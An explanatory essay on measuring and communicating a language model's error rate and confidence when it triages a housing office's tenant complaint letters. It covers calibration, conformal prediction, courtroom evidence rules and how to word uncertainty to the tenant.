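The office needs to allow for τ only if its prompt changes. If it uses one fixed prompt for every letter, the tenant needs that prompt's error rate. Results for other prompts don't affect the tenant's 6%, though the office could use them to judge what might happen if it edited the prompt. If an employee pastes in a new selection of old letters each morning, the best figure for the tenant is the average error rate over many such prompts, given with the spread between them, unless the office tests the prompt that marked the tenant's letter.

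A technical record could report both the uncertainty for the current prompt and the variation across prompts: "With the current prompt, 10 of 166 'not urgent' marks were wrong (6%, 95% interval 3.3% to 10.7%). With ten other selections and orders of old letters, the rate ranged from 4% to 11%." (All figures in this example are invented.) Merging the two into one wide interval would hide which problem the office could fix. The author guidelines included in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) also require researchers to state which source of variation an error bar captures.

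The office can't look up a typical value for τ, because τ varies so much between tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), GPT-4.1's accuracy at one kind of programming task was 46.3%, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points across four wordings of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that paraphrasing a prompt did little harm to most models' scores, but that changing individual words consistently lowered them. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that, with the same models and sets of prompts, the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in the originality of the models' ideas but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas. None of these studies changed the demonstrations in the way the office would.

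If the office tests ten prompts and picks the one with the fewest errors, it shouldn't report that test result as the prompt's error rate. If all ten prompts had a true error rate of 7%, and the office tested each on a different set of 200 letters, the best one would show an error rate of about 4% by luck. Using the same letters for every prompt reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The office should test the chosen prompt again on new letters that it didn't use in choosing.

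### How a correct count can mislead

If a provider advertises that its model gets 95% on a well-known exam, the office can't conclude that 5% of its own marks will be wrong. Bowyer and colleagues note that large public tests generally don't represent the tasks people use models for, and the exam contains neither the office's letters nor its idea of urgency. De Wynter even found that accuracy on one artificial task did little to predict accuracy on a similar one.

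The count is also only as good as the right marks behind it. Suppose the model is really wrong about 2% of letters and the officers are wrong about 5%, with no connection between their mistakes. They will disagree on

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%

of the letters. The office would report an error rate of 7%, when most of the errors were its officers' own. Shared mistakes do the opposite. If the officers have the same habit of underrating damp that the model picked up from the old letters, dangerous damp marked "not urgent" will count as correct. Eight such letters among the 156 would raise the true share of wrong "not urgent" marks from 6% to 11%, and nothing in the results would reveal it. This is worse for the tenant than random disagreement, and it's the reason to have a surveyor visit some of the flats even when both officers agree. The office should also report how often the officers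 disagreed, because a model can hardly be expected to match a standard that two experts apply differently.

A rate measured in summer may not hold in winter. Suppose the share of urgent letters doubles to 40% and the model is still as good at recognising them. Out of 200 letters, it would miss 20 of the 80 urgent ones and correctly mark 117 of the other 120 as "not urgent". Then 20 of its 137 "not urgent" marks would be wrong, or 15% instead of 6%. The model might also get worse, because winter letters describe problems that few of the demonstrations cover.

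A model can change without notice because some providers update it but keep its name, as Young suspected had happened with DeepSeek-R1. An office should ask for a dated version if the provider offers one. It can also rerun 50 fixed letters every week and see how many marks change. If the program picks tokens at random, a few marks will change even when the model hasn't, so the office should first run the letters several times on the same day to find out how many. An unusual number of changes shows that something has happened, but the office has to repeat the test to find out whether the error rate went up or down.

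The error rate should therefore come with an expiry condition, such as "valid for this model version and this prompt until 31 October, or until the definition of 'urgent' changes". It needs a date because the letters change over time, even if the model, prompt and definition stay the same.

The tenant may reasonably object that the 6% covers letters about dripping taps and squeaky hinges, and ask how often "not urgent" is wrong for damp. Suppose only 12 of the 166 letters were about damp, and 2 of those had the wrong mark. The error rate for damp would be 17%, with an interval from 5% to 45%. Even if all 12 marks had been right, the interval would have reached 24%. The office therefore can't say whether the model is worse at damp than at other problems. Specialised tests of the best models can also have too few examples of each kind. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath divides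 about 300 mathematics problems into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

Every choice of reference class involves this trade-off. Damp letters from top-floor flats in winter would be more like the tenant's letter than the whole inbox is, but the office may have received only two. To measure a rate of about 6% to within 3 points either way, it would need roughly 240 damp letters marked "not urgent". An office that gets many complaints about damp could collect them over a year or two. Until then, it should give the tenant the 6%, mention the 2 out of 12, and say that 12 letters are too few to give a reliable rate. A separate problem is that a group's error rate guarantees nothing about any one letter in it.

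### Why courts ask for an error rate

American federal courts have asked about error rates since 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, and the Court had to decide when a judge should let a jury hear scientific testimony. It told judges to assess whether the expert's method was reliable, and suggested they consider its "known or potential rate of error", along with other factors such as whether anyone had tested the method and whether other scientists had reviewed it.

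A judge usually can't tell from the design of a chemical assay or a computer program whether it works, and jurors may believe a result just because it sounds scientific. Both can weigh an error rate without mastering the method, and the other side has a specific figure to challenge.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which sets the standard for expert testimony, covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who only ran the AI and printed its answer. The judges' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to address such cases. It would have required a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert to meet the same standards of reliability as an expert.

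The rule has stalled and is not in force. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, wrote that the committee revised the proposal on 7 May 2026 but decided not to publish the new version for comment. It wanted technology experts to examine the draft first, in the autumn. Public comments had been mixed. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad, so the new version covers only AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. A later Law360 article, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

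Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the hearsay rule to cover what an AI told a witness. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reprints his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule suits this problem, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with a program.

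The committee's draft has no legal force, but it is useful because its explanatory note deals with systems that nobody can explain. The note advises judges to find such a system unreliable in most cases. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it has "a low rate of error". The note also tells judges to consider whether those studies took place in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand. For a language model working from 40 letters, that would rule out relying on a public exam score and favour a test like the office's.

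The note doesn't define "low", and neither it nor *Daubert* specifies which error rate counts. Suppose the tenant sued and the office offered the mark as evidence that the damp was minor. The office's lawyer would quote the 6% and the tenant's lawyer the 25%, and both would be correct. The 6% would be more misleading because it describes letters drawn at random from the inbox, most of them about minor repairs, and letters that lead to lawsuits are not a random selection. The judge would do better to start from the surveyor's evidence and consider how much the mark should change it. That requires the 25% and the rate at which the model correctly passes letters that aren't urgent.

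## Judging confidence in a single answer

The tenant has one letter, and its mark is either right or wrong. The 6% error rate from the office's test is an average over the 166 letters that the model marked "not urgent". Suppose 120 of them were about dripping taps and squeaky hinges, with 1 wrong mark, and the other 46 were about damp, heating and wiring, with 9 wrong marks. The error rate would then be under 1% for the minor repairs and about 20% for the rest, so 6% would not be accurate for either group. Those two rates are also averages, and dividing the letters further soon leaves too few in each group to estimate a rate reliably, as with the 12 letters about damp.

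If the office can tell which letters were easy for the model and which it nearly marked the other way, it can also measure an error rate for each group. Any probability it gives the tenant will still come from a group of letters, but from one more relevant to the tenant's case.

### Calibration and discrimination

A useful confidence figure needs both calibration and discrimination. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) measures the two separately. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

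A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

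The three programs in this table are invented. Each marks 100 letters and gets 80 right.

| Program | Confidence it reports | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for every letter | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 99% for the 80 right marks, 95% for the 20 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1 |
| C | 95% for 80 letters (76 right), 20% for the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.88 |

Program A is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an employee choose which letters to reread. Program B is badly calibrated, since 95% suggests a mark is reliable and every mark with that number is wrong. But B is easier to fix, because once the office has checked some answers, it can treat "95%" as a warning. Relabelling A's number can't sort the letters, because they all have the same one.

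### Token probabilities

Some providers report how probable each token was. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, turn these probabilities into one score for an answer of n tokens:

score = exp( (1/n) × Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens) )

This is a kind of average (the geometric mean), which stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long. It is misleading when the answers are fixed marks. If "not" has a probability of 0.7 and "urgent" is then almost certain to follow, "not urgent" scores √(0.7 × 1), or 0.84, although the model would write "urgent" alone in 3 runs out of 10. The office should multiply the probabilities instead, which gives 0.7.

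Even 0.7 is only the probability that the model writes this mark. With a reasoning model, the program calculates that probability after the model has written its chain of thought. If the chain of thought ends with "so this can wait", the probability of "not urgent" may be close to 1, even though another run might have produced different reasoning and the other mark.

### Confidence the model states

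The easiest way to get a measure of confidence is to ask the model to state it as a number. Steyvers and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, were overconfident and mostly wrote figures such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

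Good calibration on average can hide this. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had 502 people and two chatbots from 2023 predict the results of American football games, then estimate how many they had got right. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%. Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%, while people got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%.

In a typical week, ChatGPT's estimate was off by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for people. With about 14 games a week, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be off by about 10 points by chance alone, so ChatGPT could hardly have done better. But its estimate barely changed from week to week. Like program A, it could be right about its overall accuracy without indicating which predictions would fail.

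A model may express doubt in words instead. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges such as "I think" and "it is likely" correspond to particular levels of confidence. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these shares for each hedge.

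Within one task, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted the model's confidence with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different task, the same average had a typical error of 0.12 to 0.29. Different hedges also reflected similar levels of confidence, which for GPT-5 varied by only about 16% of their mean.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 when Liu and Cohan counted sentences without a hedge as a category, and 0.27 when they left those sentences out. Larger models used hedges more consistently but did not distinguish between them better. Telling models that they had a good sense of their own uncertainty made the hedges even less distinct in all four models Liu and Cohan tried.

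If the model writes "probably not urgent", the office can tell that the answer is hedged, but should not assume that "possibly" would have meant more doubt. How the tenant would understand either word is a separate question. The measure of internal confidence can also mislead, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every answer.

### Agreement between shuffled prompts

The office can test how easily the mark changes by putting the 40 old letters into 20 different random orders and running each version once. If 13 of the 20 runs give "not urgent", the mark stayed the same in 65% of them. With only 20 runs, the true rate across all orders could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

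This does not mean that the mark has a 65% chance of being right. The runs all use the same model and the same old letters, so if staff underrated damp for years, the model might mark a dangerous wall "not urgent" in all 20 orders. Changing the order might also change the model's marks on many letters that it usually marks correctly.

To find out how often a mark is right when 13 of 20 runs agree with it, the office needs held-out cases, which are letters whose correct marks are known and that weren't used to make the prompt. It can reuse the test letters from the previous section, run each in 20 shuffled prompts, and count how many runs agree with the mark from the usual prompt. The figures below are invented.

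| Runs that agree with "not urgent" | Letters | Wrong marks | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | 2 | 98% |
| 16 to 19 | 36 | 3 | 92% |
| 11 to 15 | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| 10 or fewer | 5 | 2 | 60% |

The tenant's letter falls in the third row, where 80% of marks were right, so its 65% stability corresponds to 80% confidence. At another office, the same stability might correspond to 50%. The 80% figure is rough, because 3 wrong marks out of 15 give an interval of 7% to 45% for the error rate.

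Fitting one smooth curve to all 166 letters uses the data more efficiently. Yeh and colleagues use a method called Platt scaling:

calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × log(s / (1 − s)) + b))

Here s is the original signal, and the software fits w and b to the known right and wrong marks. For the table above, w = 0.9 and b = 0.75 fit well, and a signal of s = 0.65 then gives a calibrated confidence of 79%. For letters with 20 agreeing runs, the office has to enter a number slightly below 1, because the logarithm would otherwise be infinite. Using this curve means assuming that confidence rises or falls steadily with agreement. When w is above 0, the curve keeps the letters in the same order, so it improves calibration without changing discrimination.

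An office can act on a rough figure. If it considers missing an urgent letter nine times as bad as reading a letter unnecessarily, somebody should read any letter with more than a 10% chance of being urgent. The tenant's letter has about a 20% chance, so somebody should read it, and an officer could do so in less time than it took to run the 20 prompts.

### Training a model to report its confidence

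Steyvers and colleagues trained models using the same conversion from agreement to accuracy. They sampled several answers to each training question and recorded the most common answer and its share of the samples. Then they looked up how often answers with that share had been right, added a little noise, and trained the model to state the result as its confidence. A trained model needs only one run per question.

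GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUC rose by 0.17 on new questions of the kinds used in training. On the school mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. As expected, its answers did not become more accurate, because the training rewarded the model's most common answer whether or not it was right.

The gains were smaller in medicine and law, which the training had not covered. Models trained to put a number on one answer did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not reliably improve the numbers. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains. An office that trained its model this way would have to test it on the office's own letters and measure the error rate again, because the training could change the marks.

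### Predicting the properties of molecules

*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, October 2026) tested stated confidence in a setting much like the office's, where the model has to learn a task from examples in the prompt. The researchers gave seven models a list of molecules with a measured property, then asked for the property of a new molecule and a margin of uncertainty wide enough to contain the measured value about 68% of the time. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

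| Dataset | Property | Molecules | Most examples in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | How the molecule divides between octanol and water | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| BACE | Strength against the enzyme BACE-1 | 1,513 | 1,000 |
| Antiviral | Strength against an enzyme of the COVID-19 virus | 1,006 | 844 |
| ESOL | Solubility in water | 1,128 | 976 |

Prompts contained 30, 60, 120, 250 or 500 examples, or the largest number in the table. For each dataset and prompt size, every model made predictions for the same 150 test molecules three times, and Busch and colleagues averaged the results. For comparison, they trained eight conventional methods on the same examples.

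A model can recall a value it has memorised instead of predicting it. The researchers therefore searched seven open collections of training text for the test molecules and asked the models to recall published values without giving them any examples. The first three datasets passed both checks. Six of the seven models showed signs of having memorised ESOL, so the researchers used it as a comparison.

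On the three clean datasets, every model predicted better with more examples, and typical error fell by 8% to 37% between 30 examples and the maximum. With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than every conventional method on all four datasets. On lipophilicity, its typical error was 0.60, compared with 1.17 for TabPFN, a program built for small tables of data. This advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. Asking models to reason for longer made no consistent difference.

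The stated margins were much less impressive. Busch and colleagues ranked the test molecules by stated margin and by actual error, then calculated how well the two rankings matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlations on clean data were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never exceeded 0.46. More examples improved the predictions but not clearly the correlations. The correlations were about the same for the conventional methods, so the problem may lie partly in the task.

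A weak ranking can still be useful. On the antiviral data, with 60 or more examples, keeping the half of the predictions with the smallest margins reduced a typical language model's error by 16% to 32% and TabPFN's by 33% to 51%. On lipophilicity with few examples, the most certain half of the best language model's predictions was more accurate than the most certain half of any conventional method's. On BACE and the antiviral data, the best language models were about level with the best conventional method.

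Asking the question three times helped less than asking for a margin. The spread between the three predictions ranked errors better than the stated margin in only 8 of 126 comparisons on clean data. But there were only three runs, and many molecules got the same prediction in all of them. The runs also used the same prompt, so the result is weak evidence about shuffling the examples.

The margins seem to have depended partly on resemblance. With 30 examples, models tended to state narrower margins for molecules that were more similar to their closest example (a correlation of −0.56), but similarity was only weakly correlated with actual error (−0.21). If language models treat letters the same way, a damp letter could get a confident mark because it reads like an old one, even though that resemblance is weak evidence that the mark is right.

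Busch and colleagues did not assess calibration on the clean datasets, but their ESOL figures show how an average can mislead. With 976 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5's typical error was 0.87 times its stated margin, which looks slightly cautious. But the ratio was 0.42 for molecules whose value at least one model had recalled, so those margins were too wide. It was 1.27 for molecules that none had recalled, so the margins were too narrow when the model had to predict.

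These results support using stated confidence to choose which letters an officer reads first, but a correlation of 0.3 is too weak to justify telling a tenant that the model was "sure".

### A second model's check

An office can also have a different model mark the letter and treat disagreement as a warning. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If the office gives the second model the same 40 letters, it may infer the same wrong rule, so the office should give it the written definition of "urgent" instead.

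Suppose the second model disagrees with 7 of the 10 wrong "not urgent" marks and with 16 of the 156 right ones. Then 30% of the 23 disputed marks are wrong, compared with 2% of the 143 undisputed ones. An officer who read only the disputed letters would catch 7 of the 10 mistakes. But if the second model tended to make the same mistakes as the first and disputed only 1 of the 10 wrong marks, its agreement would be little evidence that a mark is right. The office can find out which is the case only by trying the check on letters whose right marks it knows.

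### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction takes any of these signals and produces a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. "Split" means that the office keeps some labelled cases apart for this purpose. With 99 such letters and a target of at most 10% errors, it works as follows:

1. Run each of the 99 letters in 20 shuffled prompts.
2. Give each letter a score of 1 minus the share of runs that produced its right mark. A high score means that the model did badly.
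3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90 as the threshold.
5. For a new letter, score both possible marks in the same way, and keep every mark whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.45. For the tenant's letter, "not urgent" scores 1 − 13/20 = 0.35 and stays in the set, while "urgent" scores 0.65 and is excluded. With a 5% target, the threshold would be the 95th smallest score. If that were 0.70, both marks would stay, and the office would have to admit that the model could not settle the question.

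If the new letter comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right mark. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will often produce sets that contain both marks.

The 90% figure is an average over many new letters and many possible selections of 99 letters. With one selection, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. If the letters change in winter, the argument no longer applies.

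The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of letter separately. If 20% of letters are urgent, the office could reach 90% coverage overall with 97.5% coverage for letters that aren't urgent and only 60% for those that are. The tenant's set contains only "not urgent", yet in the invented table above, marks with this much agreement were wrong 20% of the time. That error rate can be consistent with 90% coverage overall, because the many easy letters make up for the difficult ones.

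The office can get a more useful guarantee by calculating a separate threshold from 99 letters that were actually urgent. The set would then leave out "urgent" for no more than 10% of urgent letters, on average. If a fifth of its letters are urgent, the office would have to determine the correct mark for about 500 letters to find 99 urgent ones. Even then, this tenant's letter could be one of the 10%.

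### Guessing instead of declining

A model that recognised its own doubt could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm, measures how often models do this on questions of fact. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it consists of 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and a grading model classes each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

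hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't answer correctly, so correct answers don't count toward it. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, was 4% in October.

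Astra's 59% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose a model answers 2,100 of the 3,000 questions correctly, gives 531 wrong answers, and declines or partly answers the other 369. Its hallucination rate is 531/900, or 59%, but only 18% of all its responses are wrong. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

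Other tests define "hallucination rate" differently. OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Anyone who quotes such a rate to a tenant would have to state which test it comes from and what its numerator and denominator are.

Artificial Analysis (2025) blames guessing partly on tests that reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones, since a model then loses nothing by attempting every question. AA-Omniscience's main score subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

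Like other public test scores, these rates don't show how often the office's marks are wrong. But the office's prompt has a fault similar to that of tests that reward guessing. It allows only "urgent" and "not urgent", so the model can't decline. The office could add a third mark, "a person should read this", and include a few old letters that deserved it. It would then have to repeat its error test and count how many urgent letters were still marked "not urgent" and how many letters the staff now had to read.

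## Writing the explanation and its limits

By this stage the office has rerun the prompt hundreds of times, counted the model's mistakes and perhaps saved a page of the model's own writing, but it still hasn't replied to the tenant. A letter about one damp wall has room for only a few facts, so nearly all of this evidence belongs in the file.

### What goes into the letter

Apart from anything the law requires, the tenant needs to know six things:

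1. The decision, and who or what made it.
2. The one or two inputs that changed the mark when the office changed them.
3. What nobody considered, such as photographs, the repair history or the wall itself.
4. How often marks like this one are wrong, and in which direction. The mistake that could hurt this tenant is an urgent letter marked "not urgent".
5. What the office doesn't know about how the model reached the mark.
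6. Who can change the mark, how to reach them and what would persuade them.

While drafting, the employee marks each sentence "tested", "reported by the model" or "unknown". "Tested" means that somebody has checked the sentence with a rerun, a count or the office's own records.

| Draft sentence | Mark | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "When we took out two old letters about damp, the mark changed to 'urgent'." | Tested | Keep it |
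| "The program marked your letter down because it was calm." | Reported by the model | Test it or cut it |
| "We do not know what rule the program used." | Unknown | Keep it, because the tenant will otherwise assume that the office knows |

The writer should cut any sentence that fits none of the marks, such as "We take damp very seriously". The tenant doesn't have to see the marks if wording such as "We tested" or "We do not know" makes each sentence's status clear.

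### Longer explanations and confidence

Experiments suggest that sending the tenant much more text than this would mainly make them more confident in the mark, even if the employee meant to help them judge the evidence for themselves.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. These estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence scores calculated from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the probabilities contained information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey. People also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

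In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest versions only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest versions).

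Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The same optimism would have been less misplaced on an ordinary set of questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because the researchers used the same questions at every length.

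The researchers also looked at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. People's estimates were more accurate with these explanations, although the researchers found this by selecting matching cases from existing data, not by running a new experiment. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, because few of them knew enough to replace an answer they doubted. The tenant is in a better position because they have seen the wall. If they learn that the mark is doubtful, they can tell a repairs officer what they saw.

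### Counts, percentages and ranges

The office can write its error rate as 0.06, 6% or "6 of every 100". *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) says it is unclear which format, if any, people understand best. It cites a 2017 review by McDowell and Jacobs, who pooled experiments in which people had to combine several figures, such as how common a disease is and how often a test for it is wrong. About 4% of participants solved these problems when the figures were probabilities, and about 24% did when they were natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within one group.

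The office's own test shows why counts help. Suppose the tenant learned that 20% of letters are urgent, and that the model marks 25% of the urgent letters and 97.5% of the others "not urgent". To find out how often "not urgent" is wrong, they would have to calculate

(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.975) = 0.05 / 0.83 = 6%

Stated as counts, the result is that the model marked 10 urgent letters and 156 non-urgent ones "not urgent", so 10 of those 166 marks were wrong. But about three-quarters of people got such problems wrong even when given counts, so the office should do the division itself. The reader then has no numbers to combine, and the review gives little reason to prefer "6 of every 100" to "6%".

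A better reason to write "6 of every 100" is that the writer then has to say what the 100 are. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence figures such as 85%. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A tenant who reads that the program is "94% confident" might likewise think that somebody has checked the conclusion.

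Using counts also keeps the office from presenting the model's stated confidence as if it were an error rate. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment that showed a program's confidence as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. The experiment did not include a raw frequency, because "72 of every 100" makes sense only for a calibrated figure.

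No format works for everybody. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that people who struggle with numbers often misinterpret numerical probabilities, and that doctors can also find risk estimates hard to understand. The office can at least use small whole numbers and avoid switching between formats such as "6 of every 100" and "1 in 17".

The explanation should also round its numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, explains that listeners take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact. Writing "6.02%" would suggest more precision than 166 letters can provide.

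A range is more honest than a single figure, since the 95% interval for the 6% runs from about 3% to 11%. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, in which stating the uncertainty around a figure reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers. Offices that worry about losing trust can therefore safely write "probably between 3 and 11 of every 100" if there is room.

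### Words such as "likely"

"A mistake is unlikely" is easier to write than any of these numbers, and it sounds kinder. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to prefer words while listeners tend to prefer numbers, and that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. A tenant who reads "It is possible that the mark is wrong" may therefore think the risk is greater if they are worried about a child's lungs than about the wallpaper.

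Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 ratings of how confident 10,000 hedged sentences sounded. To remove bad data, they used their most reliable raters to set a normal range for each level of confidence, and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average. That left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter of the total. If everyone had read the sentences as the reliable raters did, about two-thirds would have remained. Some raters were surely careless, but carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

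Speakers of different languages also interpret hedged answers differently. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each hedged answer might express, using 80 answers per language. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Language accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in ratings for the weakest expressions, 36% for the strongest and 14% for moderate ones. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weak expressions as more confident, and Japanese speakers rated the strong ones as less confident.

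Only 7 to 10 people rated each language, and GPT-5 mini wrote the answers, so some of the differences may come from the phrases it chose rather than from the readers. Either way, an office whose tenants speak several languages has the problem that "unlikely" may change meaning in translation, while a count such as "10 of 166" does not.

If a language model drafts or translates the letter, an employee should put in the figures and check them afterwards. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested whether models convert probability words to numbers and back consistently. Most did, but a few performed no better than chance.

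### "I'm not sure, but"

A writer can also express doubt without estimating how much. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI system that was right on half of the questions. For some of them, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

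| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, but the evidence for this is thin. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, people agreed less with hedged answers than with unhedged ones, and the drop was larger for impersonal hedges (84.7% to 70.9%) than for first-person ones (79.5% to 73.4%). The first-person hedges did make people less willing to use the system.

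Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They mainly made people more careful, which was bound to help with a system that was wrong half the time. The office's "not urgent" marks are wrong about 6% of the time, so if every reply began "We're not sure, but", most of the tenants persuaded to dispute their marks would be disputing correct ones. The office should save the phrase for letters whose marks it has found doubtful.

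Warren and colleagues found smaller effects in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one chatbot answer, about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence label and the answer's correctness each changed the average rating by only 0.15 points.

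People initially trusted the chatbot less when it showed its confidence as a percentage (85% or 30%) than when it showed "high" or "low". Many of the answers were wrong, so less trust may have been appropriate, and the result isn't a good argument against using numbers. Once people learned whether the answer was right, it no longer mattered whether the confidence had been shown as a percentage or a word. Trust fell further, though, when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. An office that writes "a mistake is unlikely" risks the same loss of trust if its conclusion turns out to be wrong.

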